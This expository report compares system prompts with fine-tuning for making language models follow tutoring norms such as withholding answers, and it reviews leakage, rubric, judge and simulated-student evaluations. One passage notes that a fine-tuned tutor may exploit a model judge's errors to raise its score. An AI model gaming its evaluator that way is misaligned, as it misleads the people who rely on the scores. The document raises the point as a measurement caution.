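# Prompting or fine-tuning: how far general-purpose language models can be made to follow teaching norms

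## Teaching norms and the two ways of giving them to a model

A large language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on general-purpose models, and millions of students use them to study. Developers train these models to answer questions, while a good tutor often withholds the answer, asks a question instead and judges what the student needs. A teaching norm is a rule or standard for how a tutor should act, such as letting the student try before explaining.

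A model can receive teaching norms in two ways. Prompting puts them in the text the model processes before it replies. Fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes its behaviour regardless of the prompt.

Some governments now write such norms down. The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, product safety standards for England last updated in January 2026, sets the expectation that products for learners will not give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples by default. They should begin with hints or partial steps, ask the learner to attempt a first step, and show a full solution only after "a genuine learner attempt". Connected by Data's *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* (2026) links this passage to a "schools mode", an idea pupils had raised.

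### Three kinds of norm

A hard limit, such as "do not state the answer" or "stay on the topic", forbids or requires something outright. A norm of style, such as "be encouraging" or "use simple words", governs the tutor's manner. A conditional rule, such as "explain only after two failed attempts", makes an action depend on what has happened in the conversation.

*LearnLM* (2024), a Google team's report on adapting the company's Gemini models for education, distinguishes only between hard and soft constraints. Its example of a hard constraint is "Do not reveal the answer", and its example of a soft one is "use a motivating tone". It also mentions conditional instructions, such as moving to the next topic once the user has answered three questions correctly, but doesn't put them in a separate class. Teaching requires a separate class for them because a tutor must keep track of the student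 to follow them.

The boundaries between these kinds are not sharp. Searching a tutor's reply for the answer is not enough to check "Do not state the answer", because a tutor can give a problem away without writing the result. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, therefore count a tutor as handing over the solution when it makes the remaining work trivial. Some norms of style, however, are easy to check. The Department for Education wants products to avoid statements such as "I think", and a text search would catch most of those.

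Conditional rules vary most. "After two failed attempts" requires the model to count attempts and decide whether "no idea" is one. "After a genuine attempt" requires it to judge the student's effort. The department also expects some friction, or a teacher's approval, before a learner can switch from a coaching mode to one where full solutions are easier to get. That rule applies to the software around the model, so neither prompting nor fine-tuning can implement it.

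### How a general-purpose model comes to answer rather than teach

Developers build a general-purpose model in stages, which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes a vast amount of text, largely from the web, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). A pretrained model continues text but does not yet converse. When Lambert gave one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and an internet gambling law.

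The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model still trains to predict the next token, but on carefully chosen questions paired with good replies. It learns to produce similar replies, so after SFT it answers the questions people ask it.

Training on human preferences then works on the quality of the answers. People compare two replies to the same request and mark the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a score r. In the usual form, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B for a request x is

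P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. In the last step, reinforcement learning (RL), the language model writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. SFT pushes the model towards one given text, token by token. Preference training rates the reply as a whole and also steers the model away from bad replies. Many developers now add a further round of RL in which the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. That, too, pays the model for solving the problem itself.

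Several parts of this process work against teaching. Macina and colleagues point out that pretraining text leans heavily towards questions followed by answers, and that rewards for single replies penalise a tutor that withholds information. *TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025) adds that companies ask annotators for replies that are as complete as possible in as few turns as possible, whereas expert teachers deliberately introduce friction.

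Scoring replies one at a time can undervalue a question like "What does the 4 in 3/4 stand for?", which looks unhelpful on its own but may prove useful only three turns later. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the sum of the rewards a model earns turn by turn from the reward for the whole conversation, measured against what the user wanted in the end. Ordinary preference training works on single turns, so a model can raise the sum without raising the value of the conversation.

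*Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) describes the same conflict between helpfulness and scaffolding. Scaffolding is temporary help, such as a hint or a smaller question, that leaves the main step to the student. Students' preferences do not resolve this conflict. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) mentions a classroom assistant that never showed solution code, whose users consistently wanted more direct help than was good for them. Rewarding a model for what students like in the moment would push it further towards giving answers.

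Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, measured what help students get from a model that has been given no teaching norm. They graded 14,637 replies from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to 203 students in an introductory AI course at a US university in 2024 and 2025. The model's only standing instruction was "You are a helpful assistant." The grades, from least to most help, were minimal help, prompting the student to try, hinting, explaining and solving (giving a complete solution ready for use). Solving made up 55.2% of the replies and explaining 40.3%. Only 43 replies, or 0.3%, were hints.

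GPT-4o-mini also did the grading, and it matched the human labels on 75% of a test sample. Most of its errors confused explanations with solutions. It more often mistook a solution for an explanation than the reverse, so the true share of solutions is probably higher. The figures describe one course and one old model, and they don't establish that the habit did harm. Once Lee and colleagues accounted for earlier marks and for what the students had asked, the average level of help added almost nothing to the prediction of exam scores, but the data contained so few hints that they had little to compare.

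### Changing the input or changing the weights

A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply given its input, p(reply | x). The input x contains the whole conversation so far and any text placed before it. A system prompt is text that a developer or teacher places there to tell the model how to behave. An in-context example is a sample exchange included in the prompt for the model to imitate. Both change x but not the model's weights, so they affect replies only while they remain in the input. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and therefore p itself, so it affects replies to every input, including ones its developers didn't anticipate. For example, a model that has learned to withhold answers from pupils may also withhold them from a teacher who wants an answer key.

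A system prompt is text placed before other text, and a freshly pretrained model would simply continue it. Developers train their models to treat it as an instruction that outranks the user's. *Introducing the Model Spec*, OpenAI's announcement of its first published rules for model behaviour, illustrates this ranking with a maths tutor. The developer tells the model to give a ninth-grade student hints, one step at a time, and not the answer or the full solution. If the student's request conflicts with that, the model should follow the developer. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a later version of the scheme, in which every instruction carries a level of authority. A model therefore follows a norm in a prompt only as reliably as it has learned, in training, to obey prompts.

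Wu and colleagues tested prompting and fine-tuning on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, for general collaboration rather than tutoring. Another model scored its interactivity out of 100. A prompt that encouraged follow-up questions raised the score from 46 to 62 in document editing but only from 44 to 46 in mathematics. Fine-tuning with rewards based on several future turns of conversation brought the scores to 92 and 60. The prompted model also asked for unnecessary clarification. These results date from February 2025, and the size of the gap between the two methods is not a reliable guide to current models, which follow instructions much better than Llama-3.1-8B did.

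Prompting requires only the ability to write, and it costs little. In OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens, or $0.40 per million for text that OpenAI's servers have kept from an earlier request. A system prompt of 2,000 tokens, roughly 1,500 words, accompanies every message. If 30 students send 20 messages each, the prompt adds 1.2 million tokens, which cost $9.60 at the full rate or about 50 cents if the servers keep the text. Adding example dialogues to the prompt raises the cost in proportion to their length.

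Fine-tuning requires more than prompting, though the computing can be cheap. OpenAI charges $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4.1, the larger of the two models still on its fine-tuning list, so one pass over a thousand dialogues of a thousand tokens each would cost $25. Good dialogues are much harder to get. Perczel and colleagues attribute the shortage to logistics, privacy rules and doubts about quality. They could use 100,000 hours of sessions only because Polygence, the tutoring company where two of them work, had made the recordings.

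Access to fine-tuning has also narrowed. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026 and will end new training jobs for existing ones on January 6, 2027. Existing tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models. A school or small company that wants to change weights must now use another provider or download a model, and downloading one also requires hardware and engineers. Macina and colleagues used downloadable models with 4 to 27 billion weights. A prompt can be moved to next year's model in an afternoon, although someone should test it again. Google's LearnLM team cites cost, upkeep and the pace of new base models as its reasons for relying on prompts.

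Prompting and fine-tuning differ most in whether a teacher can read the rules. A teacher can open a system prompt, find "explain only after two failed attempts" and change "two" to "three", but nobody can find that number in a model's weights. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* keeps its teaching rules outside the weights so that people can inspect and change them without retraining. A supervising program chooses an instruction for each turn and passes it to the model. A teacher who reads the prompt learns what the model has been told to do, but the model may not do it.

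OpenAI accepted that difference when it launched study mode, a ChatGPT setting that guides students with questions and hints. According to *Introducing study mode* (2025), the company used system instructions, written with teachers and other experts, because it could revise them quickly, even though this led to "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations". It planned to train the behaviour into its main models once it had learned what worked. Students could also switch study mode on and off at will. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced reminders that redirect users under 18 to study mode when they seem to be looking for a shortcut through an assignment, and hours during which the mode is on by default.

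### One wrong sum and three replies

Suppose a student writes 3/4 + 1/2 = 4/6. The student has added the top numbers and then the bottom numbers. The correct sum is 5/4.

An assistant given no teaching instructions might reply, "Not quite! You need a common denominator. 1/2 is the same as 2/4, so 3/4 + 2/4 = 5/4, or 1 1/4." This reply has qualities that preference training rewards, since it is correct, quick and complete, but it leaves the student nothing to do except copy it.

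Now a teacher adds a system prompt with a hard limit (do not give the answer) and a norm of style (be encouraging). The model might reply, "Good effort! That isn't quite right, though. Look over your working and see if you can spot the mistake." This follows both norms, but a student who believes fractions are added by adding the tops and bottoms separately will check that 3 + 1 = 4 and 4 + 2 = 6, and find nothing wrong. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on such tutors, holds that what matters is "the intervention chosen, not how helpful the wording sounds". The model could also obey the letter of the limit but give too much help, with "Write 1/2 as 2/4, then add the top numbers and keep the 4." That reply doesn't state the answer, 5/4, but it leaves the student only 3 + 2 to work out.

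A good tutor might ask, "Say you have three quarters of a pizza and I give you another half. Is that more than one whole pizza, or less? And how about 4/6?" The sum is more than one whole and 4/6 is less, so the student can discover that 4/6 must be wrong. The first answer also helps the tutor find the cause of the mistake. A student who says "more" has a sense of how big fractions are and has probably misapplied a procedure, while one who says "less" may need a drawing before discussing denominators.

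A prompt could produce even this reply, if its author foresaw the error and wrote a conditional rule for it. Perczel and colleagues doubt that this approach can go far, because they think no finite set of rules captures good teaching. They had spent months on a prompted tutor built on GPT-4, and each new case led them to write more elaborate instructions. They ended that experiment in early 2025, having tried models up to Gemini 2.0 Flash, and then trained their own model. Later in 2025 they also tested the learning modes of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in dozens of manual conversations. They informally judged that these modes, too, gave answers away and dealt poorly with confused students. A stronger model may not need a rule for every error. If it can already recognise why a student wrote 4/6, a one-line instruction to find the misunderstanding first might be enough.

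Prompts and fine-tuning both make a model more likely to follow a norm, but neither guarantees that it will. If a tutor breaks a rule with probability q in each reply, independently of the others, the chance of at least one breach in n replies is 1 − (1 − q)^n. At a rate of 2%, a conversation with 20 replies has a 33% chance of a breach, and the chance is higher if the model follows the instruction less reliably as the conversation grows longer. One discouraging remark in 20 replies does limited damage, but stating the answer once ends the exercise. A failure rate that a school could accept for a norm of style may therefore be far too high for a hard limit.

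## How a tutor model's conduct is measured

A school needs to measure how often a tutor breaks a norm before it can decide what failure rate to accept. Researchers count how often a tutor gives away the answer, test whether students solve more problems afterwards, score replies with a reward model or a rubric, and ask educators which of two tutors they prefer. These measures can rank the same tutors in opposite orders, so the result of comparing prompting with fine-tuning depends partly on which measure the researcher uses.

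### Leakage and solve-rate gain

Answer leakage occurs when the tutor states the solution the student was meant to find. The leakage rate is the share of dialogues in which this happens. Solve-rate gain is how much more often a student solves the problem after the dialogue than before it.

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, measured both the student's gain and the tutor's leaks on 500 maths problems. A language model simulated the student. They recorded how often it solved each problem alone, let it talk with the tutor for up to 16 turns, and then had it answer the same problem several more times. The gain is the solve rate (the share of answers that are correct) after the dialogue minus the rate before. A separate model checked each transcript for leaks.

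The student model still has the dialogue in its input when it answers, so it can copy a leaked solution. In an invented example, three tutors each work through the same ten problems with the same student, who attempts each problem once before the dialogue and once after.

| | Tutor A | Tutor B | Tutor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved before | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Solved after | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Solve-rate gain | 60 points | 30 points | 0 points |
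| Dialogues with a leak | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Leakage rate | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Newly solved without a leak | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Tutor A has the highest gain, (8 − 2)/10, but it stated the answers to all six newly solved problems. Tutor C has a perfect leakage rate because it writes only "Keep trying!" Tutor B ranks first on neither measure, although it is the only one that helped the student solve anything without giving the answer away.

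The models tested show the same trade-off. In tests by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 produced a gain of 39.3 points and leaked the solution in 46.6% of dialogues. Google's tutoring model LearnLM 2.0 Flash leaked it in only 0.9%, but its gain was 4.3 points. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o fell between them on both measures, with a gain of 33.1 points and a leakage rate of 35.2%. These models are old, so the figures are weak evidence of how current ones would behave. A low gain is also hard to interpret, because a tutor that makes the student do the work may need more than 16 turns. And because the final test repeats the original problem, it can't show whether a student has learned a method or only remembered the answer.

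### Scoring a reply as teaching

A reward model can score the teaching itself. For *MathTutorBench*, Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025) trained a small one on pairs of tutor replies. It learned to give a higher score to the reply with more desirable features, such as a guiding question, and a lower score to a reply that contained part of the solution. In 482 test cases where an expert teacher had rewritten a novice's reply, the model scored the expert's version higher 84% of the time. Reward models built for ordinary chat did only slightly better than chance.

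MathTutorBench has seven tasks. Two test mathematics by having the model solve word problems and break a solution into guiding questions. Three test whether the model understands the student's work by having it judge a solution, find the first mistake, and reach the right answer after a student has proposed a wrong one. In the last two, the model writes the teacher's next reply, once with a short prompt and once with a longer one that lists teaching norms. These two are scored by win rate, the share of replies that the reward model scores above the human teacher's.

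Among the 2024 models in the original results, neither skill at mathematics nor skill at finding mistakes was a good guide to the win rate against teachers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 88% of the word problems but beat the teachers only 6% of the time, while GPT-4o solved 90% and won 50% with the short prompt. Llama 3.2 3B and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B had similar win rates, 64% and 63%, although they scored 0.41 and 0.56 on locating the student's mistake. The reward model seems to detect whether a reply has the form of good teaching, but it may miss whether the question fits the student's error.

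*Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) rates tutors' replies on eight dimensions instead of giving them a single score. Four trained annotators labelled 1,596 replies from seven models and from human tutors. Each reply continues one of 192 maths dialogues that end with a student's mistake or confusion. The table gives the percentage of replies with the desired label.

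| Dimension | GPT-4 | Novice tutors | Expert tutors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the mistake | 94 | 43 | 76 |
| Points to where it is | 84 | 17 | 63 |
| Does not reveal the answer | 53 | 80 | 91 |
| Gives correct, relevant guidance | 76 | 12 | 67 |
| Makes the next step clear | 46 | 2 | 76 |
| Fits what the student said | 90 | 50 | 79 |
| Has an encouraging tone | 38 | 90 | 92 |
| Sounds human | 90 | 35 | 88 |

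GPT-4 recognised mistakes more often than the experts did, but it revealed the answer in almost half of its replies. The novices, whom the annotators rated on only 60 of the dialogues, usually withheld the answer and sounded encouraging, but they almost never made clear what the student should do next. A typical reply was "this is a good try". The novices would have scored highly on a test that covered only one hard limit, not revealing the answer, and one norm of style, sounding encouraging.

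Summing ratings across dimensions can hide such a pattern. Abdulsalam and Aroyehun (2025), in *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring*, took 2,444 replies from a larger dataset of the same kind and summed the ratings for recognising the mistake, locating it, giving guidance and making the next step clear. The larger 2024 models came close to expert tutors on this total, but it leaves out whether the tutor revealed the answer, so a model could score near expert level while often giving the answer away. The models also pressed students for their reasoning less than experts did. Their replies were longer and more polite, and politeness was associated with lower ratings.

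A rubric can also be specific to one example. Srinivasa, Che and colleagues (2025), in *TutorBench*, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, collected 1,490 examples in six science and mathematics subjects. (An unrelated benchmark in *DeepTutor* (2026) has the same name.) The model must adapt an explanation to a confused student, give feedback on a student's work, or write a hint. Experts wrote between 3 and 39 criteria for each example, and a model judge, a language model that scores replies against a rubric, decides which of them the reply meets. Important criteria have a weight of 5 and minor ones a weight of 1, while serious faults count −5. The score is

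(sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all positive weights).

Suppose a hint task has four criteria: identifies the error (5), suggests a next step (5), is encouraging (1) and states the final answer (−5). A reply that does all four scores (5 + 5 + 1 − 5)/11, or 55%. A terse hint that only suggests a next step scores 5/11, or 45%. The first reply scores higher even though it breaks the hard limit against stating the final answer, so a school that wants the limit kept would have to look at that criterion separately.

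In the 2025 *TutorBench* results, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 55.7%, just ahead of GPT-5 with 55.3%. On Scale Labs' undated leaderboard, Meta's Muse Spark is now first with 68.6%, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, is second with 56.6%. Newer models haven't always done better: GPT-5.2 scored 53.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.0%, both slightly below their predecessors. The leaderboard has no scores for the strongest models of late 2026. Its scores are lower than they would be on ordinary tutoring, because Scale kept only examples on which at least three of five earlier models had scored below 50%.

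Educators can instead compare two tutors' replies or dialogues for the same situation and choose the better one. Each tutor's score is the share of comparisons it wins. Google's LearnLM team uses expert preferences in this way. Tio, Sinha and Varakantham (2026), in *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*, object that such preferences don't directly test whether a tutor can follow a curriculum or estimate what a student knows. Preferences are also relative, so if both tutors give the answer away, one of them still wins. Every new model takes another round of expert time to evaluate, and avoiding this is the main attraction of using models as judges.

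### How far model judges agree with people

TutorBench uses Claude Sonnet 4 as its judge. On 250 examples, agreement averaged 0.75 between human experts and 0.78 between the judge and the experts. Against the majority vote of three experts, the judge had an F1 score (which is lowered by both false passes and missed passes) of about 0.8, and the best individual expert scored 0.91.

Model judges did much worse in other tests. Maurya and colleagues had two small models, Prometheus2 and Llama-3.1-8B, apply their eight dimensions, and the models' ratings correlated negatively with the human ratings on most dimensions. The human annotators had agreed well, with a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In the MathTutorBench comparison of expert and novice replies, general models prompted as judges chose the expert's reply less than 70% of the time, even with detailed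 guidelines.

Part of the difference is due to the age and size of the judges, since Claude Sonnet 4 is a much stronger model than those two. The wording of the task probably matters too. Each TutorBench criterion describes what a good reply to a particular student would contain, and the judge only has to check for it. Prometheus2 received a general definition of good guidance and had to infer what that meant for a given mistake. The high agreement on TutorBench therefore depends on experts having already decided what good teaching requires in each case, and it doesn't show that a model could decide this for them.

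Even a good judge can overstate the rate of breaches when they are rare. Suppose a tutor leaks in 2% of dialogues, and a judge catches 90% of leaks but wrongly flags 5% of clean dialogues. The measured leakage rate is 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and nearly three quarters of the flagged dialogues are clean. For a hard limit, someone should read the flagged dialogues before comparing two tutors whose rates differ by a few percentage points.

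A fine-tuned tutor may also earn its score by exploiting the judge's errors if the same model judges it in both training and testing. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues reduced this risk by training with one model as judge and measuring leakage with another, but two models can make the same errors.

### How far simulated students resemble real ones

Solve-rate gain also depends on the student. Perczel and colleagues compared how real students and a simulated student, Gemini 2.0 Flash with a prompt but no fine-tuning, talked to a GPT-4 tutor. The simulated student produced 22.2% of the words in the conversation, compared with 10.5% for real students. Its turns were longer (an average of 66 words versus 25.5) and contained more questions (about 1.9 per turn versus about 0.4). With human tutors, students produced 29.9% of the words.

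The simulated student talked twice as much with this tutor as real students did, so testing only on the simulated student would have overstated how much the tutor got students to talk. Fine-tuning the simulated student on transcripts of real students brought its figures closer to those of people talking to GPT-4.

Language models can talk like a student more easily than they can make a student's mistakes. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) used about 1,900 online maths dialogues between human tutors and middle-school students. They gave each model a dialogue up to a certain point and compared its next turn with what the real student had written. When the student had made an error, GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt made the same error 2.2% of the time. Adding an example dialogue raised that to 3.2%. Even with a summary of the student's behaviour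 in the same dialogue, the figure was only 18.7%.

Models prompted to play students were also right too often and too wordy. When one tutor asked whether the student was happy to enter an answer, the real student wrote "yes", and GPT-5 mini wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D." Real students' turns averaged about 4 words, while GPT-4.1's averaged about 11 when it was given an example dialogue. Small Llama models fine-tuned on the dialogues came closer to real students in style and in the kinds of turns they took, but they still reproduced the real student's error only 5% to 8% of the time.

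No simulation could score 100% on this test, because a real student might have answered differently on another day. Still, human raters broadly confirmed the automatic scores. The weakness on errors matters for the measures above. Scarlatos and colleagues adapted their simple prompt from the one Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used for their simulated student. A simulated student that seldom adds fractions by adding the numerators and adding the denominators will seldom test whether a tutor can find that misconception. A simulated student that tends to be right whatever the tutor does can also make a mediocre tutor look effective.

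### One reply and a whole lesson

MathTutorBench's reply-writing tasks, the Maurya taxonomy and TutorBench all present a conversation that someone else has written and grade a single reply. This can count against a tutor that waits for the student. Srinivasa and colleagues also tested OpenAI's study mode, which scored 46.9%, well below GPT-5 without study mode. Part of the gap arose because study mode often gave a partial reply and ended with a question, so it had met fewer criteria when the grading stopped. But even its complete replies were often too brief, and in one case it called a student's wrong solution solid.

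A single reply can show whether a model applies "explain only after two failed attempts" correctly once, but not whether it would hold back after the first attempt and explain after the second when the conversation contains its own earlier replies. Five guiding questions might each earn full marks, even though a student who has made no progress after five in a row probably needs an explanation.

Small samples also make it hard to verify that a tutor obeys a hard limit. Suppose a tutor gives 192 single replies, as many as the Maurya dialogues allow, and never reveals an answer. With 95% confidence, its true breach rate could be as high as 1.55% per reply, which gives a 27% chance of at least one breach in a lesson of 20 replies. To show with the same confidence that 95% of such lessons would be free of leaks, a tester would need almost 1,200 replies with no breaches.

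Tutors can also get worse as a dialogue goes on. On the longer dialogues in MathTutorBench, which average about six turns instead of three and never exceed ten, Llama 3.1 70B's win rate fell from 63% to 49%, while LearnLM 1.5 Pro's held steady. In *From Solver to Tutor*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) assessed school maths tutoring over several turns against six teaching principles. They found that leading models handled tasks with checkable answers well but struggled to apply the principles. Tio and colleagues report that tests with a simulated student usually stop after 16 to 20 turns. They extended theirs to 100, and both leading general models and specialised tutors did poorly.

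Testing a whole lesson requires a student who reacts to the tutor, and researchers nearly always simulate that student. They can also grade a single reply to a real student, but neither method captures both a full lesson and a real student's reactions, and teaching norms depend on both. Trials with real students capture both but are slow and expensive. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* reviewed 88 studies, of which 76 offered at least some evidence about teaching quality and 10 measured what people learned.

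## What a written system prompt achieves

By 2026, leading models with a system prompt for tutoring withheld the answer in roughly 90% or more of dialogues. They were worse at matching the amount of help to the student, and some small models gave away solutions even when explicitly instructed not to.

### The parts of a tutoring prompt

A tutoring prompt usually combines a role, limits, conditional steps, and facts about the student and the task. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) gives a complete example. In May and June 2025, LearnLM drafted chat messages for students aged 13 to 15 on Eedi, a maths platform used by hundreds of UK secondary schools, and 17 human tutors approved, edited or rewrote each draft before the student received it.

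| Part | Examples from Eedi's prompt | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Role | A maths tutor called Claire with a "clipped, Socratic style" | The tutor's manner and its tendency to ask questions |
| Limits | One question at a time, one line per message, no winking emoji, no giving the answer | The form of each reply and what it may contain |
| Conditional steps | Let students go if they ask to; offer a return to the lesson if they stop engaging | When the tutor changes course |
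| Facts | The question, the student's wrong choice, the correct working, the year group, a predicted score | What the tutor can respond to |

The prompt also contains sample replies for the model to imitate.

The role and most of the limits apply to every message. The conditional steps apply only in certain situations, and some of these are harder to recognize than others. A model can easily tell when a student asks to leave, but not whether a student guessed the right answer.

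The facts Eedi supplies leave the model less to diagnose. In Eedi's published example, the student is asked to evaluate 2r² − 4r when r = −2. Eedi gave the model the student's wrong choice, an explanation of the misconception behind it and the correct working, 8 + 8 = 16. Without these, the model would have to infer the misconception from a few words of chat and do the algebra itself. LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, and the tutors found factual errors in five of them when they reviewed the drafts they had changed.

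Eedi's software chose some of the sentences in the prompt. It inserted an instruction to help with more advanced concepts if it predicted that the student would score 80% or more on the quiz, and an instruction to use brief, simple language if it predicted a score below 50%. The model therefore didn't have to judge the student's level.

Instructions in a long prompt can easily conflict. Under one line of Eedi's prompt, the model should end the session if the student is rude. Under another, it should stay friendly and steer a rude student back to the task, and the sample replies include several warnings to try first. When a student has reached the right answer, the model should end the session according to one line, but according to another it may either return the student to the lesson or probe further in case the answer was a guess.

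The tutors sent 74.4% of the drafts unchanged. Of the edits, 44.3% concerned pacing, which amounts to about one draft in nine. These edits usually let a student who had found the answer move on. Eedi had given the model options for that situation but no rule for choosing between them. One tutor described LearnLM generating a suggestion to "dig a little deeper" for a child who only wanted to leave.

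Another 19.5% of the edits changed the tone or persona. Tutors often deleted emojis, and one said that LearnLM's frequent use of them came across as "a bit fake". LearnLM used them because Eedi had instructed it to include "a creative variety of emojis". Another tutor wanted to greet a student she had already helped twice, but the prompt held no record of past sessions, so LearnLM couldn't have done this even by following its instructions more closely.

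Google had already fine-tuned LearnLM for teaching, so these figures don't show how well an ordinary model would have followed the same prompt.

### Withholding the answer, from 2023 to 2026

The norm researchers have tested most is never to give away the solution. MathDial, a 2023 study that assembled a collection of maths tutoring dialogues, reported that ChatGPT gave away the solution in 66% of its dialogues. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that a prompted GPT-4o from late 2024 did so in about a third.

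In January 2026, *Rewarding How Models Think Pedagogically* reported results for three much stronger models given a teaching prompt. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) later reproduced these results alongside their own in *LLMs Are Already Good Tutors*. The combined score averages the solve-rate gain, the share of dialogues without a leak, and a helpfulness rating.

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude 4 Opus | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
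|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage rate | 0% | 9% | 11% |
| Solve-rate gain | 34 points | 35 points | 39 points |
| Helpfulness (0 to 1) | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Combined score | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

GPT-5.2 kept the limit perfectly but had by far the lowest rating for helpfulness. The simulated student gained almost as much from it as from Claude 4 Opus, so it wasn't simply refusing to help. DeepSeek-V3.2 leaked most often of the three but came first on the combined score. A school would choose GPT-5.2 if it treats the limit as absolute, but might choose another model if it could accept an occasional leak.

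Macina and colleagues ran longer dialogues, of up to 22 turns, on 494 problems and published the results in October 2026. They gave every model the same plain prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave away the solution in 5% of dialogues, Gemini 3.6 Flash in 7%, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, in 93%. Qwen3.8-27B, which can be downloaded, did so in 9%, so schools no longer have to rent a model to get one that usually withholds the solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all the dialogues, including its own, so its 5% is a little less certain than the other figures.

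These studies used different problems, students, judges and definitions of a leak, so the 66% rate and the rates of 0% to 11% are not directly comparable. The contrast within the study by Macina and colleagues is just as large and is better evidence. The remaining failures still matter in a classroom, because at a rate of 5%, one or two students in a class of 30 would receive the solution to any given problem.

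None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested models from summer 2026 with two deliberately sparse prompts, but it measured what real students learned, not leakage.

A tutor that withholds the answer must offer something useful instead. *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) had four commercial models continue tutoring conversations and graded their replies automatically. All four recognised the student's mistake at least 91.5% of the time. They were much worse at making the next step clear, scoring between 46.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 63.5% (Gemini 2.5 Flash). In the study by Maurya and colleagues, human annotators had given expert tutors 76% on a similar measure, but the human and automatic graders may have applied different standards.

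### Matching the help to the moment

A tutor can withhold the answer and still do most of the student's thinking. In *When Help is Unhelpful* (August 2026), Zhang, Ross and colleagues tested whether a more explicit prompt prevents this. They published the paper with the research institute Ai2 and called the test TutorMoments.

The researchers used transcripts of real one-to-one maths tutoring with American pupils in grades 2 to 7. Experienced teachers marked moments when the tutor had to choose between giving support and asking for harder thinking, for example by having the student explain a correct answer. The test used 520 of these moments, half of each kind. At each one, a language model took over as the tutor for three messages, and Claude Opus 4.6 played the student.

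Every model responded to the moments twice, once with each of two prompts. The plain prompt told it to use everything it knew about great tutoring. The explicit prompt described the trade-off between support, too much support and challenge, and told the model to choose according to how well the student was coping. The table gives the percentage of moments each model handled appropriately, first with the plain prompt and then with the explicit one. A model received no credit for support or challenge if it also gave more help than the moment required.

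| Model | Supports a student who needs it | Challenges a student who is ready | Avoids too much help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62 → 86 | 21 → 83 | 46 → 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57 → 83 | 9 → 79 | 44 → 91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73 → 90 | 22 → 71 | 55 → 85 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72 → 89 | 16 → 65 | 60 → 82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 → 71 | 9 → 49 | 38 → 62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 → 77 | 5 → 53 | 17 → 67 |
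| GPT-5.4 mini | 18 → 74 | 2 → 40 | 19 → 60 |

Every score was higher with the explicit prompt than with the plain one. The models mostly explained and asked leading questions when given the plain prompt, but with the explicit prompt most of them explained less and asked students to justify their answers far more often than the human tutors had. The models evidently could challenge a student, but they seldom did so without being told when it was appropriate. The explicit prompt did not work equally well for every model. GPT-5.5 still gave too much help in a third of the moments, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so in a tenth.

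The explicit prompt described the same behaviour that the researchers scored, so the gains may look larger than they would on an independent test of teaching. This is less of a problem for a school, because it writes a prompt to describe the behaviour it wants. The result doesn't show that a model will also improve in ways the prompt doesn't mention.

The scoring adds some uncertainty because Claude Opus 4.8 graded all the tutors, including itself. On a held-out set of human sessions, its labels matched the teachers' labels well for support (an F1 score of 0.93) but less well for challenge (0.64). Macina and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 moments with Gemini models as student and judge. Claude Opus 4.8 then challenged students appropriately 48% of the time with the plain prompt and 92% with the explicit one. Both studies found a large improvement, but the measured level depends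 heavily on the judge.

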